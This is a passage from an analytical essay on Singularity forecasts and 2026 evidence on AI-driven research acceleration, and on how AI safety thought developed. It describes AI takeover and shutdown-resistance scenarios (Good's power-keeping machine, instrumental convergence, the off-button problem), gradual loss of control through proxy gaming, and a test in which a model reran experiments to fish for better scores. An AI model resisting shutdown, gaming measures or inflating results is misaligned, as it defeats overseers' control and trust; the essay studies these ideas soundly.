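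Matching the brain's computing power also mattered less than Moravec expected. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* A computer that matches Moravec's brain figure would need a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to do that training. He had estimated the computing needed to run a finished mind, but developers also needed computing to train one.

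They didn't wait for $1,000 machines either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher who worked with coding agents was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at list prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. Villa was right when he told Moravec in 1998 that a machine able to help design its successors would justify a far higher price than one that replaces a single worker.

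### Vinge's open window

Vinge made two dated forecasts in his NASA paper. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites the better-known one, that people would be able to create machines of superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023. The forecast could hardly fail if we counted it as correct on the grounds that people had the means by then and lacked only the right program, as a defender might.

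The window of 2005 to 2030 is a fairer test, and it has four years left. Machines already surpass everyone at some things. In 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But Vinge's forecast requires a machine, a network or an amplified person to surpass people in every area, including deciding what is worth doing. He also expected the human era to end shortly afterwards, so if a superhuman machine appears by 2030 and people remain in charge of their own affairs, he will have been right about the date but not the consequences.

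### Good's machine and the ones that came

Good's description of the machine was more accurate than his date for it. The leading models of 2026 are very large artificial neural nets running on massively parallel hardware, as he expected in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. They learn most of their abilities instead of following hand-written rules, and developers shape their behaviour with rewards. They are also fluent in language, which he thought essential. The size is about right too. He estimated that the human cortex has at least five trillion connections, and the largest models with published sizes have a trillion or more adjustable connections.

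The way these nets learn is less like his proposal. A language model gets most of its knowledge by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and rewards come later. Good expected much of the training to come from teachers giving rewards and punishments. That would have been far slower, because a teacher has to judge each answer, while the next word of a text is already there. In his learning rule, each artificial synapse changed by chance according to its own use, whereas modern training calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the error of the whole net. Modern nets also do not need the tiny radio transmitters he proposed.

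Good also wrote in his abstract that the designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Hackaday's *Musing On AI From 1964* (2026) takes the same view and expresses doubt that our brains are just very large language models. That may be right, but a machine doesn't have to think as people do to surpass them. Engineers built a system that solved a problem no mathematician could, and they did it without the theory of memory and meaning that fills most of Good's paper. His 1958 view, that an engineer might succeed without understanding the brain, has held up better so far.

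Hackaday also highlights his expectations for hardware in 1980. He correctly expected great advances in miniaturisation. He also thought a billion pulses per second might be common in large computers by then, but processors of that speed did not go on general sale until around 2000.

Good's worst technical guess was that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared the "critical size" for an explosion. Useful machines arrived years before any machine could design its successor alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. The company describes this as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor. People therefore got the longer transition that Good had hoped research on ordinary computers would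 provide.

The warning he passed on from Fairthorne was much better. It was that small nets might mislead researchers about large ones. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who recalled that a 2023 model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that three years later a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Anyone who judged the method by its small early versions would have expected far less.

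### Has the runaway begun?

Machines now help build better machines, as Good predicted. Researchers have begun to measure whether this feedback is strong enough to cause runaway improvement, and their results conflict.

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic from August to October with access to internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the assessment's conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, an index of benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before,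 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

The estimate depends on how analysts handle the scores. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own cautions that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Some employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave this little weight, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers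 do.

The public version also omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

A single invention can also accelerate progress without starting a loop of self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

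Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could do the whole job alone. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors, without internet access, and asked for a new training method. They compared the results with a recent method invented by human researchers, which neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15 per cent after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper still didn't fully match the human method.

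This is good evidence that AI could not yet replace a research team in autumn 2026. However, the models were compared with a published success, and many human attempts at a new training method fail too, so the test doesn't show how the models compare with an ordinary researcher. It also covered only one task, and Owen and Bye say that models a year earlier would have scored far worse. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies, in which agents did all the engineering but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected the results.

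This is all consistent with METR's findings, because staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance and not from AI working alone. OpenAI's figures are consistent with that too. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour but seldom did high-level planning.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) used public data to estimate how strong the loop is. He concluded that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He published the essay in September, before METR's report, and one of his arguments was that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration.

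The two estimates can be roughly compared using *k* again, the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. The loop sustains itself when *k* reaches one. If Naam's "strength" corresponds to *k*, he puts it between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback from AI adds only 11 to 25 per cent to progress from other sources. METR's central figures imply a *k* of 0.4. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old one, and AI raised it from there to 2. The loop would then have to be 2.5 times as strong to sustain itself. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, it would have to be between about two and five times as strong.

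The calculation treats *k* as constant and ignores any help that AI gave before October 2025, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But on both estimates the loop exists and is still too weak to sustain itself, so a doubled pace is not yet the intelligence explosion Good described.

The disagreement is mostly about whether *k* will rise. Patel expects it to, because machines can check answers in AI research, as they can in mathematics, and models have improved fastest in subjects where this is possible. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. The figure is 42 if the person works 40 hours, and the estimate leaves out the time experiments take, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. By contrast, Noahpinion reports an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas in which ideas in AI research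 are probably getting harder to find. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Good's argument still lacks the premise it needs, though researchers can now collect data on it.

### What a record of misses shows

The economist John Quiggin jokes in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away, meaning that the predicted date keeps moving back. Good's forecasts fit this pattern. His central guess was 20 years ahead in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970. Moravec's and Vinge's forecasts don't fit it, since Moravec's date for a $1,000 computer hardly changed between 1988 and 1998 and Vinge's window hasn't moved.

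The early misses are also fewer and less independent than they seem. Muehlhauser found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, that people often exaggerate it, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a near-term prospect. About 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in one widely used collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. People in such groups read one another, as Vinge read Moravec, so ten failed forecasts may come from only two or three separate mistakes.

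People also remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, the largest group thought machines with adult human intelligence were more than fifty years away. That group was right, since no such machine existed by 2022.

A missed date shows that the forecaster was too confident or used a poor method, but not that the event is far off or will never happen. Suppose that someone in 1965 gave a 50 per cent chance to an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and spread the other 50 per cent evenly over the following century. That person would have put a 5 per cent chance on the ten years from 2027 to 2036. By the end of 2026, with no such machine, 37 per cent of the original probability would be left, and the chance for those ten years would have risen to about 14 per cent. However, the misses would also be a reason to trust the person's assumptions less,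 which would tend to lower that estimate.

Recent forecasters have often erred the other way, by expecting progress to be too slow. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra compared the growth of computing with several guesses at how much a general AI would need, a method descended from Moravec's. Her result centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late, according to Astral Codex Ten. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Moving every date later because Good and Simon were too early would have made these forecasts worse.

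OpenAI's timetable was more accurate. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and that September it announced that it had succeeded. But OpenAI defined the goal, did the work and judged the result, so this was closer to keeping to a schedule than to making a forecast. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. After METR's report, several forecasters brought their dates forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI in 2027 that could fully automate AI research at somewhat under 50 per cent. Such an AI would still fall within Vinge's window if it arrived two years later, in 2029.

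## Was this one tradition, and what did the AI safety field take from it?

The writers' own references only partly support the usual account of the Singularity, in which the idea passed from von Neumann to Good, then to Vinge and then to Moravec, with each building on the one before. That account wrongly puts Moravec after Vinge. Vinge relied on Moravec's *Mind Children* for the date when hardware would match the brain, and Moravec had been publishing such estimates since 1976.

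### Who had read whom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good cited only his own work for the intelligence explosion: his 1951 review of Hartree's book, his IBM lecture and his 1962 essay. Of the 112 works in his reference list, 29 are his own and none is by von Neumann, Ulam, Turing or Wiener.

Reference lists don't show what people learned by talking. Good had discussed machine intelligence with Turing at Bletchley. In the 1965 paper he credited the mathematician Max Newman, another Bletchley colleague, with remarking in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". In the 1958 lecture Good passed on something Wiener had told him about artificial neurons, and he also cited von Neumann, but only on how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

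Some of the wording suggests a closer connection. Von Neumann told his Illinois audience in 1949 that machines building machines could become "explosive" above a "critical size", and Good used "critical size" and "explosion" nine years later. But the Illinois lectures were not published until 1966. Both terms were familiar from nuclear physics, and Turing had also borrowed from it in 1950, when he asked whether a machine could be "super-critical". Good could have taken the words from Turing, from conversation or from a newspaper article about the atomic bomb.

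| Link | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Butler to Turing | Turing named *Erewhon* in his 1951 talk | Turing knew the idea that machines might take control |
| Turing to Good | They worked together and discussed thinking machines | Influence is likely, but nobody has traced the explosion to Turing |
| Von Neumann to Good | Good cited him on unreliable parts | Good knew some of his work on automata |
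| Good to Lukasiewicz | Lukasiewicz nearly repeated Good's opening sentence in 1974 | Direct borrowing |
| Minsky and Vinge | Minsky wrote an afterword for Vinge's novel, and Vinge later cited Minsky's *Society of Mind* | Each knew the other's work |
| Good to Vinge | Vinge quoted Good in 1993, ten years after his own column | Vinge found a forerunner |
| Moravec to Vinge | Vinge cited *Mind Children* in 1993 | Vinge used Moravec's estimate |

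The familiar lineage seems to come from Vinge's 1993 paper, which put Ulam's sentence and Good's passage one after the other, then referred to Moravec, Drexler and Minsky. Vinge also listed about ten works of fiction, including *Dune* and stories by Poul Anderson and Larry Niven, which later accounts mostly leave out. Moravec kept a copy of the paper in his web directory, so by then the two men knew each other's work.

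No known earlier text combines Ulam and Good in this way, although one may exist. Later histories have made the connection look stronger than it was. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, write that von Neumann used "singularity" for a point at which progress becomes incomprehensibly fast, and that Vinge drew heavily on Good. But Ulam's sentence doesn't mention comprehension, and Vinge had published his idea long before he quoted Good.

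### Did the ideas pass from mind to mind?

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser argued that these ideas changed gradually as people passed them on, rather than coming from a few great men. His timeline gives novelists a larger place. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), for example, a program that spreads from computer to computer learns to improve its own intelligence, protects itself, gathers resources and fakes its own death to grow in secret. The timeline omits Ulam's sentence. For Muehlhauser, von Neumann matters because of his lectures on machines that build machines.

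The timeline is good evidence that many people had such ideas, but a list of dates can't show that one person got an idea from another. In 1966, Jones and Cade both described a race between states to build a superhuman machine, and the Cold War could have suggested it to each of them separately. When a reader doubted that the timeline was worth the effort, Muehlhauser answered that it could help people estimate how often thinkers reach these conclusions independently.

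Muehlhauser, who was then running the Singularity Institute, added that he had already met every good idea he found in the old literature elsewhere. So by 2012 the institute's researchers apparently knew all the valuable ideas in these texts. They may have inherited some and worked out the rest themselves.

Another reader complained that the timeline left out sceptics, and Muehlhauser asked for examples of criticism from before 1993. Samuel's reply to Wiener in *Science* is one example. A history that includes only people who believed in the danger makes agreement look more common than it was.

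The evidence suggests that these ideas had several separate origins rather than one. Von Neumann started from the problem of how machines reproduce, Good from what a perceptron could do, and Vinge from how to write about a superhuman character. The ideas became a shared tradition in the 1980s and 1990s, when Vinge's paper and the extropians' reading lists introduced new readers to several of these writers at once.

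### What became of the explosion

Later writers kept Good's term "intelligence explosion". When Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their 1998 argument in 2008, Yudkowsky titled one of his contributions "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", and Hanson titled one "AI Go Foom", using a slang word for the same event.

Bostrom kept the idea of an ultraintelligent machine but loosened the definition. He used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". Good had required his machine to surpass people in every intellectual activity, whereas Bostrom's could be worse at a few. Bostrom also deliberately left open how it would be built, so an uploaded mind or a network could qualify.

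His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the explosion part of a longer argument about the danger of AI. As Burden and colleagues summarise it, sudden progress would produce an AI that pursues goals and can dominate the world. Almost any goal would lead such an AI to cause a catastrophe, so building one would be disastrous unless its designers were very careful. Good's explosion is one way the sudden progress could happen.

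Other researchers then asked whether the argument needed sudden progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first. He also described how people could lose control gradually. In his scenario, companies and governments hand more work to AI systems and train each one on something they can measure, such as the number of reported crimes. Each system pursues the measurement instead of what people wanted, and together the systems gain more influence over the future than people have.

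In this version, the danger does not depend on Good's intelligence explosion, so doubts about runaway progress, including Hanson's, are not enough to dismiss it. This version is closer to Wiener's example of a bottle factory that ruined its owner without being more intelligent than he was.

Drexler had argued in 1986 that people could confine superhuman machines. In 2019 he proposed that advanced AI should consist of many separate services, each with a limited task and limited resources, which people could combine to do superhuman work. This approach restricts the machine's job rather than its surroundings. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts. Burden and colleagues add that a general agent would probably be more competitive, so companies would eventually build one. Vinge had made much the same objection in 1993 to building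 strict rules into a machine's mind.

### The machine that won't switch off

Writers in both periods also described the danger of relying on an off switch. In 1970 Good described how a machine could keep its power supply, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints. The machine recommends who should operate it and advises paying them well. It chooses older men, who won't worry about losing their jobs, and later replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

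Good's story doesn't explain why the machine would try to stay on. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave a general reason in the 2000s: a machine that no longer exists can't achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. He argued that machines with very different goals would therefore tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom developed this argument into what he called instrumental convergence.

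Nate Soares and colleagues then studied a machine with an off button, which chooses whatever has the highest value for it. They found a problem with each way of valuing a shutdown:

- If a shutdown is worth less than carrying on, the machine tries to prevent it.
- If a shutdown is worth more, the machine tries to make people press the button.
- If the two are worth the same, the machine has a reason to gamble.

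The last result is the least obvious. Suppose ordinary work and a shutdown are each worth 10 to the machine, while a gamble gives 20 or 0 with equal chances. The gamble is also worth 10 on average. But if the machine can get itself shut down whenever the gamble fails, it gets either 20 or 10, an average of 15, so it prefers to gamble.

Good saw that people must watch the machine's motives, and the later work shows why ordinary-looking motives can cause trouble. Muehlhauser listed a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky beside Good's passage, but this only shows that the two are similar. The later argument is weaker than it looks because developers do not choose goals at random, even if most possible goals are dangerous. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, observed that most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, yet engineers build aeroplanes with all the windows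 closed. Developers must still be able to recognise a dangerous goal and remove it, however, which is harder if the machine hides it.

### Did the field begin again in the 2000s?

Burden and colleagues see a "paradigm shift" in the 2000s, from speculation about the future to more rigorous work that used decision theory and Bayesian probability, which gives rules for updating beliefs on evidence. Their main examples are Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Yudkowsky, for instance, proposed that a machine should act on people's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what they would wish for if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. This addresses Minsky's worry that people don't know what they want, but it leaves open how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky meant it as a design philosophy, not as instructions for building anything.

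Good, a leading Bayesian statistician, had already applied the mathematical tools to the subject. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* described reasoning as logic plus probability and discussed the principle that a rational person maximises expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability). Good added that the calculation should allow for the time and effort spent thinking. But he applied these ideas to perception and memory, and did not ask what a powerful machine would do if it maximised expected utility, a question that Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom later took up.

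Some of the people were also the same. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both argued about superhuman machines on the extropians' list, and Muehlhauser credited discussions there with many ideas that they and others later published. Bostrom's 1998 paper already used his definition of superintelligence. The Singularity Institute first aimed to build a safe superintelligence, as its founder had wanted to do in the 1990s. It turned to safety research only later, and eventually dropped "Singularity" from its name. Yudkowsky now considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete.

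The same people therefore continued while their questions changed, so the two accounts are compatible. The claim that the work became rigorous needs qualifying, because a theorem about machines that maximise expected utility can be correct and still be little help in understanding a real machine that does not behave that way. Burden and colleagues point out that people are intelligent without being consistent maximisers.

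The field changed more sharply after 2012, when neural nets began to improve quickly. Until then, most work on these risks was theoretical, as Wiener's had largely been. Afterwards, researchers could examine actual systems and test whether particular training methods produced the behaviour they wanted. Much of the field also moved from "superintelligence" to "transformative AI", which is defined by a system's effects on society rather than its intelligence. Good's comparison with the cleverest person matters much less under that definition.

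### Machines and the apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, traces the tradition much further back. He argues that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed the structure of their forecasts from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts, such as the Book of Revelation. In the pattern Geraci and Robinson summarise, the world is divided into mind and body, or software and hardware, and people suffer because biological minds learn slowly and bodies die. A glorious world of computation will replace this one, and people will enter it by uploading their minds. Moravec imagined a "Mind Fire" sweeping across the universe, and Kurzweil wrote of the universe "waking up".

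Geraci also puts a different founder, Moravec, at the centre of his account. He treats Ulam and Good as early hints and mentions Vinge only in a note. This suits a history of the hope of transcendence, but it would be a poor history of the intelligence explosion.

The pattern fits Moravec and Kurzweil well. It fits Vinge badly, since he offered no assurance of salvation and thought the new era too different to fit ideas of good and evil. Religious language was common among these writers even when the full pattern was missing. Vinge ended his paper with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has passed beyond human comprehension, and Good joked that man would probably build "the deus ex machina in his own image".

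Similar structure is also weak evidence of borrowing. Anyone who expects technology to end death will describe a painful present and a better future, whether or not they are thinking of apocalyptic texts. And even if Moravec did borrow the pattern, his hardware forecasts came true early. Someone's wish to live forever is a good reason to discount their confidence in uploading, but it doesn't show that uploading is impossible.

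In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees similarly likened belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven. He placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". But in 2012 he helped to found a Cambridge research centre that studies risks to human survival, including those from AI.

### Eugenics and the TESCREAL bundle

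Syed Mustafa Ali, writing in the same symposium, objected that Geraci had left out race and colonialism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on a related subject in 2024. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they ask why artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI and trace much of the motivation to eugenics. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

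According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the paper distinguishes two waves of eugenics. The first followed Francis Galton and tried to control who had children. The second emerged in the 1990s, when biotechnology made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two. According to Globaia, a digest of the paper, he developed transhumanism while president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But it quotes a text he wrote in 1957, before his presidency.

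The early Singularity texts contain some support for the connection with eugenics. In 1962 Good hoped that specially bred men and women might bring about an explosion in science if machines reached a ceiling. However, his argument about machines that design machines is neither stronger nor weaker without this eugenic proposal.

*Against TESCREALISM* objects that tracing a movement to eugenics is a genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief by its origin. It adds that having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather does not make someone a eugenicist. This is a fair reply to anyone who says the history refutes the forecasts. But Gebru and Torres also ask why people want to build such machines, and the origin of those people's ideals is relevant evidence for that question.

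The grouping itself is harder to defend. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions, for instance that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. But people who share these assumptions can reach opposite conclusions. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cost lives, while Yudkowsky, one of the bundle's best-known members, wants an indefinite pause because he expects AI to kill everyone. Torres, one of the bundle's critics, also supports a moratorium on AI research.

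Brennan argues that the real dispute with Torres is about facts. People who think AI might cause human extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. This is largely right about priorities, but values still make a difference in cases like that of Moravec, who was content for machines to replace people.

The history would be a reason to doubt the forecasts if they had inherited a mistaken assumption from it. One possible mistake is treating intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit. Ashby did this when he calculated that an amplifier might give a person an IQ of a million. Nobody knows what such a score would mean. Good's definition doesn't need a single scale, because it compares a machine with people at each intellectual activity.
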